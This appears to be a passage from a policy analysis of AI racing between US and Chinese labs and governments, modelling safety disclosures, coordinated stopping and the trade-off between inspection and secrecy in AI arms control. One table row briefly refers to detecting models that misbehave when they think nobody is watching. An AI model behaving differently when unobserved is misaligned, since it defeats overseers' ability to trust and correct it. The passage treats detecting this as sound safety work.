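In Ding's game, confirming the danger makes acceleration less attractive to the rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason to doubt this in the worst cases. If a catastrophe would ruin the winner and the loser alike, waiting doesn't protect a competitor from its rival's mistakes. The competitor would suffer the same harm whether it moved first or second, so that harm doesn't affect its decision about when to move.

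There is little evidence of the effect. After the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave selected users access to its cybersecurity tools, but the programme had been running since February. Ding finds nothing in the public record to show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. A clearer case comes from mathematics, where OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours were about progress rather than danger, but the case shows that a rumour can be enough to prompt a competitor to act.

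### Warning in private

A laboratory can also warn software makers and other defenders confidentially. Suppose a private warning earns it the same reward of 1.5 but reaches fewer defenders and lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3. The laboratory then gains 20 × 0.02 + 1.5 = 1.9, compared with 2.1 for a public warning.

An advanced laboratory gains 0.2 by going public but expects to lose 2x from the rival's reaction, where x is the probability that the rival accelerates after a public warning. If x were above 0.1, every advanced laboratory would warn privately. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. If x were below 0.1, every advanced laboratory would go public, and the rival would always accelerate. Both cases contradict the assumed value of x, so x must be 0.1.

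| | Public warnings only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Rival accelerates after | 75% of public warnings | 10% of public warnings |
| Dangerous findings reported to defenders | 18% | 39% |
| Average change in accident risk per dangerous finding | +0.14 points | −0.9 points |

The private channel also makes public warnings less provocative, because the rival knows that many advanced laboratories now warn privately. This depends on the government rewarding both kinds of warning equally. If it gave prizes or legal protection only for public warnings, it would push advanced laboratories to warn publicly again.

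The calculation assumes that the rival never learns of a private warning, but a sudden wave of security updates could reveal it. The defenders also cannot include anyone who would tell the rival's developers, so a message through the US-China incident channel would not count as private. However, a software maker can send a security update to customers in both countries without revealing which AI model found the flaw. Such an update could protect Chinese hospitals without alerting Chinese laboratories to the warning.

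### Seeing a rival stop

A government can also disclose that its developers have stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms developing a dangerous technology, and suggest that the analysis may also apply to the United States and China. In their model, the risk comes only from further development, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. Each also fears that the other may be a type that never stops. They define trust as the probability that the rival is willing to stop when that serves its interests.

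In the main example, if we take the unit of time to be a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year. Future profits are discounted by 10% a year. While either firm is still developing, disasters occur at an average rate of one a year. Each firm can expect the equivalent of 10 years of current profits if both stop immediately, but only 1.18 years' worth if both race forever.

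The firms could stop together on a date both expect, or one could stop first and hope the other follows once it notices. The table gives the expected value of each choice, in years of current profits, when trust is about 8%.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Stop together | Keep racing until the rival's stop is visible | Stop first | Race forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
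| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | They can stop together |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Nobody stops |
| 5 months | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 | Stopping first pays |

With a four-year delay, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a firm does better to stop on the expected date and hope its rival does too. With a one-year delay, waiting is safe enough that both firms wait, so neither stops. With a five-month delay, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon, so going first is worth the risk. Early stopping therefore ends when faster detection cuts the delay below about 2.3 years, and resumes when the delay falls below about seven months.

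With a four-year delay, the three zones of trust are:

- Below about 7%, both firms race until disaster.
- Between 7% and 30%, they may both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 30%, stopping first pays whenever the rival seems too likely to hold out. At 50% trust, two willing firms would both race forever at most 19% of the time.

These percentages look low because stopping is worth so much more than racing in this example. The recovery in the last row of the table is only partial. With 8% trust and a five-month delay, the theory guarantees only that two willing firms will both race forever at most about 75% of the time.

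*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) considers firms that can slow down and speed up again, and that do not suspect each other of being unable to stop. For these firms, a longer delay before internal progress becomes visible always makes breaking away more tempting, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. So a modest gain in visibility is most likely to backfire when distrust is deep and stopping is hard to reverse.

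### When only one laboratory slows down

Even a pause that everyone can see may have little effect on rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories as AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. The laboratory that does best wins a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

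| | Restrained laboratory's research share | Other laboratories' research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | None restrained | 50% | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

One laboratory acting alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would, and most of that comes from its own restraint. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would still have dropped to about 61% if its rivals had not slowed down, so their slowdown lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

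The rivals respond so little because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, while that speed improves its chance of winning the prize. A racing laboratory will accept one more month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as a common rule would require.

The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If Gan started from 25%, a common rule would lower the risk by 21 points instead of 69. The comparison also covers laboratories within one country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies related ideas to countries, concludes that restraint by one country leaves it exposed to foreign progress.

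Gan applies the analysis to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, the laboratories would race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%.

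### When only one side can see

Most of these results assume that both sides are equally well informed about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues make capabilities either private to both states or public to both. *Racing to Ruin* gives both firms the same delay in noticing that the other has stopped. Gan assumes that rivals know how far the restrained laboratory has slowed and trust it to keep its word. Only Ding's game is one-sided, since one laboratory speaks and the other reacts.

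Nobody has solved the one-sided versions of the others, but their two-sided results suggest how disclosure by one side would work. Suppose Washington publishes its capabilities and Beijing does not. Beijing can then cut safety if the race is close and relax if it is not. Washington cannot tell how close the race is, so it cannot relax even when it is far ahead. It would therefore face the full danger when the race is close, but get only part of the relief when it is not.

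The two countries' access to each other's models is also uneven today. The US government can download many of the leading Chinese models, while the best American ones are closed. More American disclosure would therefore narrow the gap in what each country can examine, and more Chinese disclosure would widen it.

Stopping may be more likely when only one state can quickly see that the other has stopped. The value of stopping first depends on how quickly the rival would notice, while the temptation to wait depends on how quickly a state would notice its rival stopping. Suppose Beijing would see an American stop within five months, but Washington would need four years to see a Chinese one. In the example above, Washington would gain by stopping first (1.24 against 1.18). It could not expect Beijing to stop first, because doing so would be worth only 0.86 to Beijing. Washington would therefore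 stop, and Beijing would follow if it were willing.

Washington would not know for years whether Beijing had followed its lead. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that has stopped cannot restart, so this uncertainty does not affect Washington's choice in the paper. A real government could restart and would come under pressure to do so.

### What to publish, share privately or hold back

A safety report can contain facts about what a model can do, warnings about a danger, and methods for making models safer. These affect a rival's pace differently, so a government or company should decide separately whether to publish each one.

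Facts about capability are the most likely to speed up a rival, especially if they include how the developer achieved the result. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) reports that competitions produced about 2.3 times as many new records in phases when entrants could see the leading solutions as in phases when they could not. Gan finds that racing would slow to the coordinated pace if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead. But if only one country publishes, its rival can use those findings without sharing any in return.

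Safety methods are better to give away. Gan calculates that making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to their old pace. But they would use some of this gain to go faster, so the risk would fall only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit would be lost.

For any piece of information, let σ be the fall in accident risk if everyone can read it, and σ_c the fall if only chosen recipients can. Let d be the rise in accident risk if the rival accelerates, x the change in the chance of this if the rival learns the information, and y the chance that a private message leaks. The effect on safety is then

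- σ − dx for publishing,
- σ_c − dxy for sharing privately, and
- zero for holding back.

The safest choice is the one with the highest value. Publishing is safer than sharing privately only if the benefit of reaching more people, σ − σ_c, is greater than dx(1 − y). The table applies this condition to three items, using invented figures in percentage points, with d set to 5 and y to 10%.

| Information | σ | σ_c | x | Publish | Share privately | Safest choice |
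|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to catch models that misbehave when they think nobody is watching | 2 | 0.5 | 10% | +1.5 | +0.45 | Publish |
| A warning that a model can find serious software flaws | 3 | 2 | 50% | +0.5 | +1.75 | Share privately |
| Exact scores of an unreleased model | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30% | −1.3 | −0.05 | Hold back |

If the information would help attackers, the harm they could do must be subtracted from σ. By this reasoning, Anthropic was right in April to send details of unfixed flaws to software makers privately. The benchmark results it published alongside the warning are harder to justify on safety grounds, because defenders didn't need them to fix the flaws.

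Opening up alone can also slow the rival down. If Beijing greatly overestimates an American laboratory's lead, publishing an accurate capability score could slow the race, as an accurate count of Soviet missiles might have done in 1957. A government should therefore estimate what its rival already believes before publishing a capability result.

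## Agreeing on access that neither side can exploit

A government that grants access unilaterally chooses what to show. When two governments negotiate access, each has to let the other see enough to catch cheating, and some of what it reveals may help the other in a later conflict. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that it explains why states sign so few agreements to limit weapons.

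Coe and Vaynman argue that states fail to reach agreements because they refuse inspections that would reveal too much. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat, but inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch any cheating at once, whether or not either government was trustworthy.

### The least that deters and the most that is safe

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to declare every training run above a certain size. Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might cheat, here Beijing, and one that monitors it, here Washington. They find similar results when each state monitors the other and either might cheat.

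In each period, say a year, Beijing can work secretly on an undeclared model. If the work succeeds, Washington finds out immediately, because Beijing wants to use its new strength in negotiations. If the work has not yet succeeded, Washington detects it with probability τ (tau).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of one unit next year | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that a year's secret work succeeds | 0.1 |
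| k | Cost of a year's secret work | 0.1 |
| S | Surplus from the deal, which is the most Washington can offer Beijing for complying | 1 |
| G | Beijing's gain from a successful secret model, compared with being caught and punished | 6 |

Beijing complies if the reward it expects to lose by cheating is at least as large as its expected gain from cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

With these values, the condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.44, so Washington needs a detection probability of about 43%. This threshold is the model's transparency requirement. The deal needs no inspectors if American intelligence agencies can reach 43% by themselves, but Beijing has to let inspectors in if they can manage only 30%.

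The security requirement sets an upper limit on the detection probability, τ. Washington will keep the deal only if doing so is worth at least as much to it as exploiting what its inspectors have learned, perhaps by copying a training method or sabotaging a data centre. In a simplified example, keeping the deal is worth 8 to Washington and exploiting the access is worth 5 + 5τ. Beijing can then safely allow a detection probability of up to 0.6, and any level between 0.43 and 0.6 will support a deal.

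If the same access gave away twice as much, exploiting it would be worth 5 + 10τ and the safe maximum would be 0.3, so no deal would be possible. If the two sides split the difference at about 0.36, Beijing would still gain by cheating and Washington would gain by exploiting what it saw.

The next table changes one value at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Change | Detection needed | Deal if the safe maximum is 60%? | Deal if it is 30%? |
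|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | Yes | No |
| Gain from cheating falls to 4 | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Gain from cheating rises to 8 | 65% | No | No |
| Secret work succeeds 15% of the time | 75% | No | No |
| Surplus from the deal rises to 2 | 16% | Yes | Yes |

In the full model these values affect one another, so the table shows only the direction of each effect. Faster AI progress makes a deal harder because secret work is more likely to succeed before anyone notices it. Washington and Beijing can improve the chances of a deal by choosing limits that are less tempting to break, as well as by improving inspections.

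### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that hid the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, that office also protected him, and the United States was trying to get him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites more than visits to any others. Senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

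Coe and Vaynman think that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. Nobody can know whether Washington would have accepted a clean report. But the case suggests that if a Chinese laboratory turns away American inspectors, American officials should not treat the refusal as a sign of guilt before asking what else the inspectors would have seen.

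Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Armies and air forces were harder to check, because civilian factories could switch quickly to making military aircraft. France insisted on inspections for these, and Britain refused. British stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how low they were, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany. Similarly, a government may turn away AI inspectors to hide a weakness, such as a testing agency with hardly any staff.

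The talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles are the best test of the theory, because the same two states negotiated over the same weapons twice. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged that the inspections would be good enough.

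Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger, deciding that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987. Better inspections may not fully explain the agreement, because Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds and was improving relations in other ways.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts that for thirteen years afterwards, thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*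 (2026) points out that AI has no comparable instrument for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens.

### Separating the evidence from the secrets

The neutron detector worked because it could measure what made a missile illegal without measuring what its owner wanted to hide. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, asks whether AI monitoring could do the same. He draws on two ideas from political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use it, and so how much else an inspector is likely to see.

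| Technology | Are military uses easy to distinguish? | Is it widely integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in the 1970s | Yes | No | Limits that satellites could check |
| Warships between the wars | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspections |
| Production of nuclear fuel | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Satellites since the 1970s | No | Yes | Repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

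AI looks most like the satellites because the same data centre can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and many parts of the economy and the armed forces use AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous.

Daley is more hopeful about large training runs. They need thousands of chips and a lot of power, so they are easier for outsiders to observe than most software. But an inspector who checks a run could also learn how fast the country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do secret work. Some kinds of evidence are easier to separate from these secrets than others.

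| Evidence of compliance | What else it could reveal | Can the two be separated? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | The country's total computing power, and where to attack it | Hardly, because the count is itself a secret |
| Power use and network traffic | Breakdowns and the pace of experiments | Partly, if a device reports only whether use crossed a limit |
| Records of a training run | The developer's methods | Partly, with fingerprints and a sealed room |
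| Result of an agreed test | How capable the model is | Largely, if only a pass or fail leaves the building |
| Interviews with staff | Anything they know | No |

An agreement to test Plover would therefore be safer for Beijing than an agreement to prove that no undeclared model exists. That was already the hardest safety claim to support, and the evidence for it also reveals the most.

The inspected state also needs to know what the other side has collected. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls this demonstrable control. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and how long they stay, and can confiscate their notes, but cannot stop them from looking around or remembering what they saw. A fixed camera is easier to control, because both sides can agree on its angle and resolution.

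By this measure, AI is a poor inspection tool. To convince Beijing that an AI system was picking out only violations, Washington might have to reveal how the system worked, and even its designers might not be able to explain its conclusions. An old, well-understood sensor could be more acceptable, even if it detected less.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political rather than technical judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

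Daley argues that in AI the problems of detection, spying and politics make one another worse. Beijing fears what American analysts could infer from its data, so it shares less. Washington is then less sure that Beijing is complying, and opponents of the deal in Washington use that doubt to demand more access, which makes Beijing more afraid of spying. Using AI to analyze the data better can speed up this loop, because it finds more secrets as well as more violations. Beijing also has to consider what future systems could extract from data that Washington has stored.

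A small example shows how a better monitor can prevent a deal. Washington needs a 43% chance of detecting a violation, and Beijing will tolerate 20 units of leaked information.

| | Older tools | Better tools |
|---|---|---|
| Detection gained per visit | 5 points | 8 points |
| Information leaked per visit | 2 units | 5 units |
| Visits Washington needs | 9 | 6 |
| Visits Beijing can allow | 10 | 4 |
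| Deal possible? | Yes | No |

The new tools detect 60% more per visit but leak 150% more. They would help only if they increased detection by nearly as much as leakage. If American critics raised the standard to 60%, even the older tools would fail, because Washington would need 12 visits.

This argument applies to monitoring inside the rival's territory. Better monitoring from outside usually helps, because states do it whether or not they have an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. By then the superpowers had also put their missiles in underground silos, which made them easier to distinguish from space rockets. Daley has no case in which better tools ended a negotiation over AI, so the loop is a prediction.

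He proposes three main remedies:

- Design the monitoring so that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, which he calls filterability. The inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but not across a whole agreement with a hostile state.
- Test the objections as well as the technology. Experts whom both sides trust would estimate how likely each way of cheating is to work, using scenarios agreed in advance, and publish the uncertainty but not the methods. During the test ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on disputed assumptions about geology and construction.
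- Start joint technical trials before either government commits itself to a treaty position.

Daley also wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in steps. Inspectors need to discover a banned run before the developer copies the model. These measures could slow the loop but would not break it. Filterability would help most in the example above. If it cut the better tools' leakage from 5 units a visit to 3, Beijing could allow six visits, the number Washington needs.

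### Six kinds of terms

A negotiator has several ways to arrange access.

| Terms | What they reveal | Who gains most | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | The same kinds of sites and records in both countries | The side that is behind | Equal visits expose unequal secrets |
| Unequal access | More about whatever outsiders know least about | Both, if they match the exchange well | Critics at home call it one-sided |
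| Jointly run evaluator | Agreed test results | Developers that need foreign trust | Deadlock, or a substituted model |
| Third-country host | Results to both governments, and perhaps more to the host | The host | Spies, or pressure on the host |
| Joint trials before a treaty | What the tools can detect and what they leak | The side with fewer verification engineers | Delay, or lessons in how to cheat |
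| Joint laboratory | Nearly everything about the shared model | The side that is behind | One side secretly builds a better model |

When two states agree to check each other's compliance, they usually use their own inspectors. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 31 agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties' own inspectors did the checking in 58 of 61 cases. Giving both sides equal access is also easy to defend at home. But with AI, a visitor to the leading laboratory learns more than a visitor to the second-best one. This was less of a problem at Votkinsk and in Utah, where inspectors on both sides were looking for weapons that both states already knew how to build.

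Unequal access can correct for differences in what each side already knows. American officials in the Cold War thought their country's openness let Moscow learn a good deal without inspections. If Beijing has a 35% chance of detecting American cheating from news reports and its own intelligence, and Washington has only a 20% chance of detecting Chinese cheating, equal inspections would give Beijing more access than it needs. For each side to have a 43% overall chance of detecting cheating, Beijing would need inspections with an independent 12% chance of success, and Washington would need inspections with about a 29% chance.

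For released models, China is the side with less access, because the best American ones are closed. The two governments could trade access. For example, Chinese evaluators might test a closed American model without its outer filters, while American inspectors check the chip records at a Chinese data centre. Both governments would find it hard to prove at home that the exchange was fair. They would also need to revise the terms if Beijing restricted foreign access to its models.

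Unequal inspections have worked before. After the First World War, the Allies supervised German disarmament closely enough to satisfy even France, but Germany had been defeated and had no choice but to accept them.

A jointly run evaluator could return the same result to both governments. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee. It would check the developer's recorded data much as Cankaya's sealed room would, without revealing the developer's methods or the evaluators' questions. Harack thinks today's secure enclaves are good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because their designers did not plan for attacks by great powers. Scher and Thiergart assume a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks.

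A jointly run evaluator would also face more ordinary problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that a developer might submit a weaker model and that AI abilities are still outpacing the tests. Neither China nor the United States has a single institution clearly in charge of model evaluation, according to Asia Society, so it isn't obvious who would appoint the staff. Hiring them would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the two governments shared control equally, either could block a finding against itself.

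A third country could provide the building, the guards and perhaps the evaluators. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since AI companies from both countries are opening offices there (Ang 2026, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*). In principle the evaluators would tell each government only whether the other had complied, which would avoid the trade-off. According to Coe and Vaynman, this may fail if the host is not impartial enough to report a violation, or if one side plants spies among its staff, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. The two governments would need to trust the host less if it provided only the building and did not judge the models. Either way, a copy of the model has to leave its home country, and a developer may find that riskier than letting inspectors in.

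International institutions do have an advantage over the parties' own inspectors in challenge inspections, which follow a suspected violation. They carried out 9 of the 13 in the agreements that Chennery and colleagues examined. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments tend not to request these inspections when the suspect has a powerful friend. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

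Joint trials are the least risky way to start. Engineers could use an old model and a small set of chips to measure what the proposed tools miss and what they leak. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would change too much in two decades, so Daley recommends short rounds, which could begin as parallel national exercises. Success on an old model would not prove that the tools could handle a secret new one. Both sides would also learn the tools' blind spots, and a government could keep asking for more trials to avoid signing anything.

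The most ambitious proposal would largely replace inspection with sharing. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that AI is too useful in civilian life for states to disarm. But a model can be copied at almost no cost, so the leader could end the race by sharing its best one. The leader might instead share an inferior model and keep a better one secret, so they want the two governments to merge a leading laboratory from each country and give it enough money and chips to stay ahead of every other lab. Each country would get its own version of the model and about half the computing power for running it.

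Partners in a joint laboratory share its secrets, so they no longer need to separate evidence from secrets, but they still need to look for undeclared models. The laboratory would make a secret project easier, because either government could take home what its researchers had learned and add a little more work in private. The proposal works only if neither country can secretly outdo the joint laboratory, so it depends on the same accounting for chips that makes inspections intrusive.

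### Why the leader might refuse

Daley accepts the objection that a country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to give its rival access. If a big enough lead would give a country a lasting advantage, even an agreement that only requires warnings about large training runs would weaken that advantage, so only the country behind would welcome the agreement.

One reply is that the leader cannot be sure its lead will last. Let q be the probability that it will. In an invented example, a lasting lead is worth 100 to the leader, a race that produces no lasting lead costs it 10, and an agreement to stop racing is worth 20. The leader should sign if

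20 ≥ 100q − 10(1 − q), or q ≤ 27%.

A narrower agreement, in which the two countries promise only to warn each other, is easier to accept because the leader can go on developing its models. If the leader keeps 60% of the value it expected from a lasting lead, the agreement is worth 20 + 60q, and the leader should sign if q is no more than 60%. Testers put the leading Chinese models only a few months behind the American ones, which should make Washington cautious about assuming that its lead will last. But some American officials may expect AI that improves itself to turn even a short lead into a permanent one.

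Goldstein and Salib reply that winning can be dangerous, because a rival that fears domination may attack first. The leader could therefore gain by showing that it is not about to dominate. Access helps only if it would reassure the rival. If inspectors discovered that the leader was further ahead than they had thought, an attack could become more likely.

The leading companies do not all share the objection. Amodo Design reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support research on tools for pacing AI development. They did not offer access to their own laboratories, but the request suggests that some people at the leading companies would like the option of slowing down.

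Washington could also begin with terms that concede little and would not let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories. The Center for American Progress proposes that the two governments define what kind of threat would justify slowing down, set up a working group on how each uses testing, and jointly declare that research on controlling AI should be shared publicly.

Daley assumes that both governments want warning badly enough to accept some monitoring, but he says he has not shown this. Washington's statements are mixed. Bessent has ruled out a pause but expects talks about how to test models before their release. A country in the lead might take this position if it expected to lose much more from limits on its speed than from talks about testing.
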